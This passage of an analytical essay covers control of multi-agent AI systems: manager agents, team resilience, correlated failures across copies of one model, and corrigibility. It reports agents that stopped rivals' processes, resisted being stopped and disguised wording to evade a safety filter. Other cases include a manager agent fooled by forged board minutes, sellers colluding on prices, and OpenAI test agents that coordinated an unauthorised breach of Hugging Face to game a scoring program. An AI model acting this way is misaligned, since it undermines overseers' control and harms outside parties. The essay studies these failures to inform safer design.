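The 98% can't be used to predict how often real disputes will end peacefully, because the 120 runs repeat a single dispute that the researchers designed. The experiment also doesn't measure how often disputes arise, because the researchers assigned the conflicting tasks. They gave the agents root access (full control of the server) as well. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that conflicting tasks and root access rarely occur together in normal use, which makes the experiment closer to a stress test. All the models were versions of Claude, and every run used three copies of one model. The essay adds that Anthropic published no code or formal paper, so anyone replicating the result would have to rebuild the test from a description.

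Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the experiment, but doesn't specify the behaviour. Its system card, published two months earlier, describes one possible source. Several Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems when a fault in the surrounding program started some of them in the same folder, sharing files and a limit on requests. They stopped one another's processes and tried to avoid being stopped. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reacting to words in their reasoning, and began disguising the words they used.

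No researcher set up this conflict, so it is evidence that such fights can start by accident. The instructions were compatible, though, since solving one problem doesn't prevent anyone from solving another. The agents were fighting over shared resources, and separate folders and request limits would have removed the cause. Anthropic found only this one instance in its monitoring of internal use, and estimates that behaviour of this kind made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Most of those outputs presumably came from agents with their own workspaces, so the figure is a poor guide to how often agents that share one will fight.

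## A manager agent in charge

None of the three agents on Anthropic's server could overrule the others. The obvious alternative is to put one agent in charge. Making one agent chief executive did little to help the swarms that built fantasy games. Anthropic has published much more about a manager agent it placed over another agent that ran a small shop.

### The shop and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that managed an automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius gave discounts indiscriminately, sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss and lost money overall. A December follow-up, also called *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase in which Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius a manager named Seymour Cash.

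Cash was supposed to pressure Claudius to perform and to stop the discounts and giveaways. It could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a private chat channel. In one message, Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval and that no price could go below a 50% margin.

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these can cost a shop more than discounts do. For example, a shop that cut its 20% discounts on $3 drinks from 100 a month to 20 would save $48, but a rise in refunds on the same drinks from 10 to 30 would cost it an extra $60. Anthropic gives only the proportions, so it is unclear whether the shop saved or lost money overall.

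Cash turned down over 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money despite its manager. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their prompts.

Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic gives much of the credit for this improvement to fixed procedures. New instructions made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them to a customer. Its prices became higher and its delivery times longer, but both were more realistic. Better tools also helped. The inventory system now showed what the shop had paid for each item, and payment links let Claudius collect money before ordering. Anthropic says Cash, the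 manager, "wasn't much help" and may have been a hindrance. It considers a third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, a more successful addition, partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's.

That is the company's judgement, and nobody tested it by running the improved shop without Cash. Anthropic had also moved the shop to newer models, Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and kept changing the setup throughout. Its employees were also getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

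Anthropic says part of the problem was that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed locking in a price for onions to be bought in January, Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Neither agent noticed that US law has banned onion futures since 1958, and Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed this out.

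### A forged board decision

In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test both versions of the shop. According to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, the journalists first persuaded Claudius, working without a manager, to drop its prices to zero. After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to the version with Sonnet 4.5 and Cash. Cash stopped the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests.

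Then a reporter showed Claudius forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Cash's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed this on to Cash. After the two discussed it, Cash accepted it, and everything was free again.

The reporter only had to persuade Cash that it was no longer in charge, not that free snacks were good business. Cash learned of the supposed decision from the agent it was supervising and had no reliable way to check it. The forged document could not have removed Cash's power to approve prices if that power had depended on a setting that only Anthropic's staff could change.

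Something similar had happened inside Anthropic while employees were voting on a name for the manager. Claudius mistook the vote for an election to the job itself and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to step in and give the position to Cash.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the trouble at the newspaper may also have occurred because Claudius's context had filled up with instructions and conversations. The model also had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic offers to customers.

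*The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Anthropic's next experiment in agent commerce was Project Deal, in which agents traded employees' belongings. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs, which kept using manager agents, now runs shops and cafés, each with a lead agent as chief executive and subagents for purchasing, customers and logistics. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the vending machine business was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring, and he doubts that people could do much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so, and he gives no figures for how much the lead agents contribute.

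In a trial with about 25 Fortune journalists, an Andon Labs agent called Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they had not been. A manager agent that has to approve every decision could have the same problem.

### Faulty agents in different teams

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al., 2024) tests how much damage one faulty agent does under different team structures. The study uses six existing systems, two for each of three structures. In a linear team, work passes down a chain. In a flat team, agents exchange messages as equals. A hierarchical team has a higher-level agent, such as a judge that hears two debaters and gives the final answer.

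The researchers created faults either by rewriting one agent's instructions so that it would make subtle errors, or by inserting errors directly into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. The other agents were not told about the fault. The tasks were programming, arithmetic, translation and judging the quality of texts. The table shows average scores out of 100 with GPT-3.5.

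| Structure | No fault | Rewritten instructions | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 48.0 | 21.7 | 31.7 |
| Linear | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Flat | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 |
| Hierarchical | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 |

Scores fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones, averaged over both kinds of fault and two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. These models are long out of date, so the ranking of team structures is more interesting than the scores.

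Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the higher-level agent seeing several answers to the same problem. If one debater is wrong, the judge can choose the other's answer. This advantage depends on duplicated work as well as authority. An orchestrator that gives each subagent a different part of a job has no second answer to choose from.

Checking can also protect a team that has no manager. One linear team's programming score fell from 76.2 to 43.3 when researchers rewrote an agent's instructions. The score recovered to 75.0 when they told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an agent to inspect and correct every message.

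A much larger study found almost the opposite ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with the messages between agents in more than 29,000 tests, for example by delaying, losing or shortening them. With these faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, linear teams 3.3% and hierarchical teams 3.2%.

The hierarchical and flat teams in this study differed in an important way that their labels don't describe. The hierarchical team had one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor had no other source if the worker's message went missing. The flat team was a chain with an extra connection that carried the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the decision. This connection raised the success rate by about 66 points when the final handoff was lost, but the structures differed by less than a point when a message was lost before the worker had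 produced its evidence. Most of the faults in the main test affected the final handoff, which helps explain the large overall gap.

Zhou and colleagues sometimes counted a run as a failure because required evidence was missing, even if the answer was right, so the 3.2% also isn't the share of correct answers. But both studies suggest that a team can keep a fault from spreading if the deciding agent has another way to get the information, which a hierarchy may or may not provide.

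A manager also needs a way to act on the faults it notices. *PANDA* (2026) describes tests in which one agent always returned irrelevant search results. Magentic-One, which has a central orchestrator, had no way to replace that agent, although it did better when other agents had overlapping knowledge. It also completed no tasks when agents crashed, but neither did the other existing systems in the comparison, so this result isn't evidence against central control in particular.

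### A fault at the top

In their main tests, Huang and colleagues put faults only in agents doing the work, such as a debater, not the judge. They then tested faults in higher-level agents. In Camel, where one agent instructs another, programming accuracy was 62.2% with no fault, 29.3% with a faulty worker and 25.3% with a faulty instructor. In MetaGPT, it was 50.0% with no fault, 26.8% with a faulty programmer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager.

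In both systems, the fault did more damage in the manager than in the workers, but the difference was only seven or eight of the 164 problems. The comparison may also mix two kinds of fault. The paper says these tests used rewritten instructions, but the workers' scores match those it reports elsewhere for altered messages.

The result was more striking in AgentVerse, which has a planner, a solver and a critic. When the researchers rewrote the solver's instructions to make it faulty, AgentVerse got 8 of 50 arithmetic questions right. It got 7 right when the solver and critic were both faulty, but only 1 when the solver and planner were. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers altered messages instead of instructions, with 7 right for a faulty critic and 6 for a faulty planner.

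A bad plan can spoil the work of agents that are functioning well, because they carry it out competently. The problem is worse with more obedient agents, as when GPT-5 followed another agent's bad instructions in the MAS-FIRE tests. Because an orchestrator's failure affects so much of the system, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping durable records of the orchestrator's state and being able to replay its work. It says this matters more for reliability than adding another worker.

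Managers are not the most common source of failure, however. Chen and colleagues attributed 18% to 29% of the failures in TraceElephant to orchestrators or planners, and about half to agents doing concrete work such as browsing or editing code. In *Multi$^2$* (2026), a two-level system tested on simulated household tasks, the planner's goals caused only 2 of 54 failures on familiar kinds of task and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones. These figures don't measure how much damage the managers' faults did.

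### What the manager is told

Even a manager with excellent judgement has to rely on what other agents report. In an August 2026 test by Anthropic, an agent had to rely on a scout that lied. In each episode, the agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it couldn't observe.

Anthropic compared the models with a policy of trusting everyone and a policy of ignoring the liar as soon as its reports had contradicted two other scouts. At high rates of lying, Mythos 5 made roughly two mistakes in 12 decisions (about 85% accuracy), and the Sonnet models made between four and five (62%).

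A single contradiction doesn't show who is lying. If one scout says a bridge takes 20 minutes to cross and another says 50, the agent knows only that one of them is wrong. If a third scout also says 50, the agent has reason to distrust the first, including on roads that only the first has seen.

When a manager divides work efficiently, so that every subagent covers a separate topic, the subagents' reports can't contradict one another. The manager can then catch a false report only if it looks implausible or the manager checks it independently. Some duplicated work is therefore worthwhile, though it helps less if the sources share an error.

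A manager can also learn from experience which agents to trust. *MonoScale* (2026) tested routers, agents that choose a worker for each task. Routers using strong models did very well with three good workers, but when unreliable workers joined, even a router using Gemini 3 Pro could do much worse. A router using a small Qwen model did not get worse as more workers joined if it had first practised on tasks designed to prepare it for the new workers.

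Even when one of the agents has the right answer, the orchestrator's final answer may be wrong. *OrchestraBench* cites a test on hard science questions in which at least one agent was right 95.5% of the time, but the orchestrator's final answer was right only 87.4% of the time. No orchestrator is guaranteed to close the whole gap, because it isn't told which agent is right.

A subagent can also obstruct a manager without lying about anything the manager could check. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), a professor's agent tried to arrange a meeting with teaching assistants, but one assistant's agent kept making excuses. With one model, the professor's agent often booked the meeting and then cancelled it when the excuses arrived. With another, it often booked nothing and waited for the professor to decide.

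### One controller or five

Suppose a company divides its work equally among five agents, each of which controls its own share and has an independent 1% chance of failing in any month. The chances that at least one fails and that all five fail are

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

P(all five) = 0.01⁵ = 1 in 10 billion

If a single controller with the same 1% failure rate runs everything, the chance of some failure and the chance of total failure are both 1%. Alternatively, all five could vote on every question, and the majority decision would fail only if at least three of them failed.

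| Arrangement | Some work fails | All work fails | Average share of work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Five controllers, each with a fifth of the work | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| Five controllers voting on everything | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Dividing the work replaces rare, total failures with more frequent small ones, without reducing the average loss. A retailer might prefer this, because it can survive one branch closing for a month but not all of them closing at once. A hospital that regards any leak of patient records as a disaster might prefer one controller, which would have about a fifth as many incidents.

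One controller is also easier to test and watch. If the company could cut the controller's monthly failure rate from 1% to 0.2% by focusing all its checks there, the average loss would fall by 80%. The company would still face total failure in one month out of 500, on average.

Voting improves both figures, but it takes about five times as much work and requires decisions that can be compared. For example, if five agents each design a different bird for a game, they can't vote until somebody decides which differences matter.

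The figures for five controllers depend heavily on the controllers failing independently. If one failure in ten had a cause common to all five, they would all fail together in about one month in 1,000, which is 10 million times the rate in the table. Possible common causes include a shared model and a mistake in the task description. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) found that errors in an input shared by a whole team lowered accuracy more than errors given to only one agent, in every combination of model and team design it tested.

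The calculation also leaves out losses from poor coordination. Five controllers whose work has to fit together can each do well and still produce a program that doesn't run. A single controller that avoided such conflicts could have a lower average loss even if it were no more reliable than each of the five.

### One organisation responsible for every agent

The company that runs a manager agent can limit the agent's authority from outside. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, classifies deployments by who governs the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change any part of the system on its own authority, as an insurer can with its internal claims-processing system. Under federated governance, several organisations agree on common rules but can't control one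 another's agents. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority.

An organisation can have singular governance without appointing a manager agent. It might give every agent fixed permissions and have staff settle conflicts. If it does appoint a manager agent, it remains responsible for what that agent approves, because it chose the arrangement and could have changed it. An insurer that wrongly rejects a claim can't excuse itself by saying that one of its agents authorised the rejection.

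Reid and colleagues advise organisations to choose controls suited to the type of governance they have, decide whether to deploy the system at all, and keep governing it after deployment. One control they describe is an approval checkpoint in the program around the model. Anthropic used this kind of control in its shop by not giving Claudius access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. Such a checkpoint works even if the manager and the shopkeeper agree on a bad purchase.

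People can't review everything, though. Cash ruled on more than 900 requests for lenient treatment, and a large company's agents could generate that many in minutes. One risk of multi-agent systems, according to Reid and colleagues, is that the demands of oversight may outgrow people's ability to intervene. A company can reserve human approval for large payments and other actions that are hard to undo, and let the program enforce fixed limits on the rest.

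A company that governs every agent still can't control what outsiders tell them. The forged minutes came from a customer, and Cash treated them as an order from its superiors. The program should therefore verify who is asking before it suspends a manager, changes its powers, or shuts an agent down. When a Fortune journalist asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control to a human, it refused. That was reasonable if the journalist had no authority over Vendo and Andon Labs could shut it down without its agreement.

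## Copies of one model that went wrong together

The shopkeeper and the manager in Anthropic's shop ran on the same model, and neither noticed that the onion contract was illegal. Their actions did not contradict each other, but they shared a blind spot. Shared blind spots are the main danger of the fourth kind of unified control, running every component on the same model. Some group failures look similar but come from the messages agents exchange or from how a manager divides the work, and these need different remedies.

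### Thirty agents and one branch name

In an early version of the fantasy-game experiment from August 2026, Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time. Eighteen of them created a Git branch named "mvp-game-loop". The chance that two agents picked at random from the 30 had both chosen that name is (18 × 17)/(30 × 29), or 35%. If each agent had chosen independently from 1,000 equally likely names, any two would have matched 0.1% of the time.

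Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their model, the surrounding program and their context. When all three are the same or similar, agents tend to act alike, even with a huge number of options. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When a swarm had to build something impressive, over half the agents chose a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that compiles itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

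A duplicate branch name is easy to prevent, since a program can add each agent's number to it. Identical demands on a shared resource do more damage. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

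Asking more often helps an agent only while the others ask less. Different models might have flooded the queue too, since they would have had the same incentive, and Anthropic describes no run with mixed models. Computer networks have long dealt with this problem by having each program wait for a random time after a refusal, and longer after each further refusal. The delay should come from a random number generator, because copies of one model might well pick the same number if they chose it themselves. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on such rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts, motivations and model. A limit enforced by the queue itself, which is a simple form of single authority, would not depend on any of these.

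Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

### Sellers that matched prices

Agents that act alike may all cooperate or all refuse to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but they all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Anthropic's agents played this game repeatedly and could discuss their moves. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

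In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents cooperated at the customers' expense. Three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. Such sellers normally undercut each other, because if the wholesale price is 10 and everyone charges 15, a seller that drops to 14.99 takes all the customers. With a private channel, the sellers explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

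Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers who compete hard also end up charging the same price, close to cost. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how far above cost the matched prices were.

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 15 group risks, includes a clearer test. Three sellers with a cost of 10 set prices for ten rounds and could send each other non-binding messages. No prompt mentioned coordination. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices climbed over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or above. This happened in one of five runs with basic prompts, in none of five when the prompts also advised sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when the researchers added a patient, reward-seeking personality to that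 advice. If the personality had no effect, all three collusive runs from the last two groups would still fall in the personality group by chance one time in twelve. The study therefore shows that sellers can drift into collusion without instructions, but it provides little evidence about how often or why they do.

In another of the study's tests, agents A, B and C shared one processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, but only 20 hours were available at a low price. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, who was already next. Some of A's reasoning described C as an ally. When the move was free, A and C tended to alternate until they had used all 20 cheap hours, and B could not finish. Charging $80 for the move made this less common.

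The alliance was unfair to B, but the rules gave the agents a good reason to form it, because it let them complete two jobs instead of none. In the ordinary order, all three would have finished their first stage in 18 hours, but none could then have afforded the second stage at the higher price.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues also found that groups drifted towards the majority's opinion even when the moderator had at first opposed it. When one agent had the status of an authority, others abandoned plans that met the required standards and adopted its view. In the competition tests, warnings to be fair often failed to stop exploitation that the rules still rewarded.

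### How a shared cause changes the odds

As the earlier example of a company with five controllers showed, the chance that all of them fail together depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Engineers who rely on copies as backups need to know how far the copies depart from independence. Suppose that a share s of each copy's failures comes from a cause that hits all five at once, and that each copy fails with probability p overall. Then

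P(all five fail) = sp + (1 − sp)q⁵

where q is the chance that a copy fails for a reason of its own. If p is 1% and s is a tenth, the first term is 0.1% and the second is less than one in 10 billion. Almost every total failure therefore comes from the shared cause.

The same cause limits how much voting can help, because it makes all the copies wrong at once. The table gives the chances for five copies that each fail 1% of the time.

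| Share of failures with a common cause | All five fail | At least three fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

A majority vote reduces failures a thousandfold if the copies fail independently, but only tenfold if a tenth of failures have a common cause. In that second case, adding a hundred more copies would hardly reduce failures further.

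Experience is a poor guide to the size of the share. If the share were a tenth, the company would have a 91% chance of going eight years without seeing all five copies fail in the same month. It would learn more by giving every copy the same difficult or misleading input and counting how many make the same mistake. Real causes may affect only some copies, as with 18 of the 30 agents, but three failures out of five are enough to make the majority vote wrong.

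### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

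OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had given them a common goal, but many had the same problem, an impossible task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

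The messages had begun in May. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how agents in separate experiments built on each other's work over about two months. OpenAI wiped the message board while making repairs after an outage in early July. The people in charge of the repairs did not understand the board's significance, and later agents created a new one.

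The agents also set up some unified control of their own. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that started the new board handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget. The successor then assigned jobs across the group. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled had at some point received assignments that traced back to it. Shared files had owners, and agents could ask others to hold off or veto a plan. When one owner stopped responding, another agent weighed whether breaking the single-writer rule would be worse than leaving a file missing. It announced a countdown, received no veto and replaced the file. The rules often worked less well. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and others overwrote shared work despite requests to wait.

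Some agents took their peers' behaviour as a reason to join in. One recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but went on with the reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated over the harm to a real company, then went ahead when a peer posted permission and a six-minute deadline. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack took part. A few refused on ethical grounds, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

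Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents would have had a reason to join even without loyalty to their peers.

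The agents also shared a mistaken belief, drawn from a paper about the test, that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI says its own version of the test included no such check. Most of the agents already had answers that would have passed, so the attack could not have improved their scores. More discussion didn't correct the error, because the agents had all relied on the same description of the test.

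OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of multi-agent training, in which models learn to delegate work and exchange messages. According to Anderson, OpenAI also thinks that training models to work as subagents under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to other agents. This is plausible because a model rewarded for following an orchestrator's messages may also follow those from an unfamiliar agent. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication grew more common over a training run that contributed to the main model involved, but that run could have changed other behaviours too. A direct test would compare two models trained identically except for the multi-agent part. The independent investigation did not cover training.

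It is also uncertain how much being in the group changed the agents' behavior. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those who used it may already have been inclined to misbehave. Comparing them with agents that had the same impossible tasks but no board would help separate the group's influence from this prior inclination. The agents also ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding program it uses for ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. The incident therefore can't show how often ordinary users' agents would do something similar.

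About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the other 5% or so were GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same company. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently did not act as a check on the research model. The investigators then had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

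### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

The Hugging Face agents were already cheating or close to it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether a team of agents doing ordinary business work would behave as ethically as the same model working alone. They used 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical behavior. Ten involved writing a consultant's proposal and drew on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One of these was about how a regional bank could grow and raise its profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks involved writing software, one program to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views, and another to decide which hospital patients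 to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails until one of them wrote the proposal. The single agent received the same list of roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing. A model graded the proposals for business value and for compliance with principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the software tasks, the researchers could run the programs and count false articles or missed cases, so they didn't need a model to grade the results.

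With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap narrowed from 2.92 points to 2.27 on a seven-point scale. Human raters also judged 74 proposals, and gave those from single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for those from organisations. The raters were members of the public, not specialists in ethics or law.

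The researchers' reading of the transcripts suggests how the organisations went wrong. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, mostly did not. Colleagues ignored emails raising these concerns, then stopped writing to the senders. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The agent that had to approve it had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

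This is mainly a failure of shared context, because the same model behaved better when one agent could see the whole problem. Varying the organisation's size, roles and connections in 90 ways made little difference, but changing the model made a large difference on two of the three kinds of task. The table shows how much lower organisations scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

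| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

On the news task, switching from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 raised the scores of single agents and organisations by the same amount, 0.213. That was enough for an Opus 4.5 organisation to score higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent, but with either model, organisations scored lower than single agents by the same margin.

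The result also doesn't extend to every company's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in organisations, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own published guidelines, they found a difference in only some scenarios. The researchers chose tasks that set profit against ethics, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about routine office work. They claim only that good conduct in a single agent does not guarantee good conduct in a group, and that developers should therefore test both.

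### Agents that would each wait for approval

A mathematical argument leads to a similar conclusion about corrigibility. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), an agent uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off. The multi-agent version by Agrawal and colleagues, the source of the threshold for waiting discussed with the server dispute, includes an example with two advertising campaigns.

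Each agent can launch its campaign without asking the marketing manager, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, 40% of the budget goes to the first and 60% to the second. The manager knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly (β = 1). The table gives the first agent's expected payoff.

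| First agent's choice | Second agent scraps its campaign | Second agent launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Ask the manager | 0.49 | −0.18 |
| Scrap | 0 | −0.48 |

If the second campaign isn't running, the first agent prefers to ask the manager before launching its own. If the second agent launches, asking becomes risky, because the manager might refuse the first campaign and leave only the second, which the first agent expects to lose money. Launching without asking at least takes 40% of the budget away from the second campaign. The second agent reasons the same way, so both launch.

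The earlier threshold gives the same answer if one applies it to what the agent's campaign adds. With u₁ and u₂ as the values of the two campaigns, the first agent's launch changes the result by

z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂)

This has an expected value of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The agent waits only if the expected value is at most half the variance (0.16), so it launches.

An agreement to wait would not necessarily help. In the advertising example, the first agent would break it, because launching while the other waits is worth 0.41 to it and waiting is worth 0.39. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, two countries' defence systems each get 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Neither would break an agreement to wait, because acting alone yields only 4.

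These margins are very small, and the model has only two agents, which choose at the same time and cannot communicate or learn. Real language models don't calculate expected payoffs so exactly. The example still suggests a simple remedy, which is to have the advertising system reject any launch the manager hasn't approved, so that neither agent has the option that causes the problem.

### Mixing models

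Using different models should reduce the share of failures with a common cause, but it can make agents worse at working together. In the Google and MIT experiments, mixing models lowered scores only for teams with an orchestrator. Most of the mixed teams included a weaker model, so the drop was larger than it would be for two equally good models.

Whether mixing different models is worthwhile depends on how the agents' work fits together. Suppose that 10% of failures among five copies of one model have a common cause, compared with only 2% among five different models, but that misunderstandings between the different models raise each agent's failure rate from 1% to 1.5%. If the agents vote on the same question, mixing models lowers the chance of a wrong majority from 0.10% to 0.03%. If each agent does a different part of a job and every part must work, mixing models raises the chance that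 the job fails from 4.5% to 7.2%.

It is therefore better to use a second model for checking than for building parts that have to fit together. A monitor can read another agent's actions and raise an alarm without negotiating over the work, so mixing models causes it few problems. Anderson argues that monitors should always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families, because something in a shared environment could make many copies misbehave at once, and a monitor running on the same model might be affected too. Anderson also cites research by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), which found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to limit.

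A different model can still make the same mistake if it reads the same misleading document, as the Hugging Face agents did with the paper on scoring. The model also needs to be clearly responsible for the overall result. In Shen and colleagues' news task, the agent that approved the misinformation strategy had already written a better program, so it was able to find a better answer. Reviewers in those teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, and a reviewer from another company with the same narrow assignment might well have done the same.

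## Incoherence inside a single model, and whether coherence makes an AI safer

Copies of one model often make the same mistake, but a model can also make a different mistake each time it gets the same question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which pattern becomes more common as models grow more capable and tasks get harder. A very capable AI that failed in the same way every time might be pursuing a goal its makers never intended. If its failures had no pattern, it would be a "hot mess", the term co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein used in 2023 for an agent whose actions don't serve any consistent goal.

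These experiments concern only one of the four meanings of unified control, use of the same model. The related debate over whether to build one capable agent or many services with limited roles also concerns shared context and single authority.

### Bias, variance and incoherence

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and a model answers it four times. The average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

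error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

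Every answer in the top two rows misses by two. The model that always says 12 is consistently too high, while the one that alternates between 8 and 12 is right only on average. Because the measure is a share, it doesn't depend on how large the errors are, so a model that alternated between 9.9 and 10.1 would also score 1.

This differs from incoherent action, which doesn't require variance, since an agent could contradict its own plan in the same way every time. The researchers later renamed their measure "error-incoherence" to avoid such confusion.

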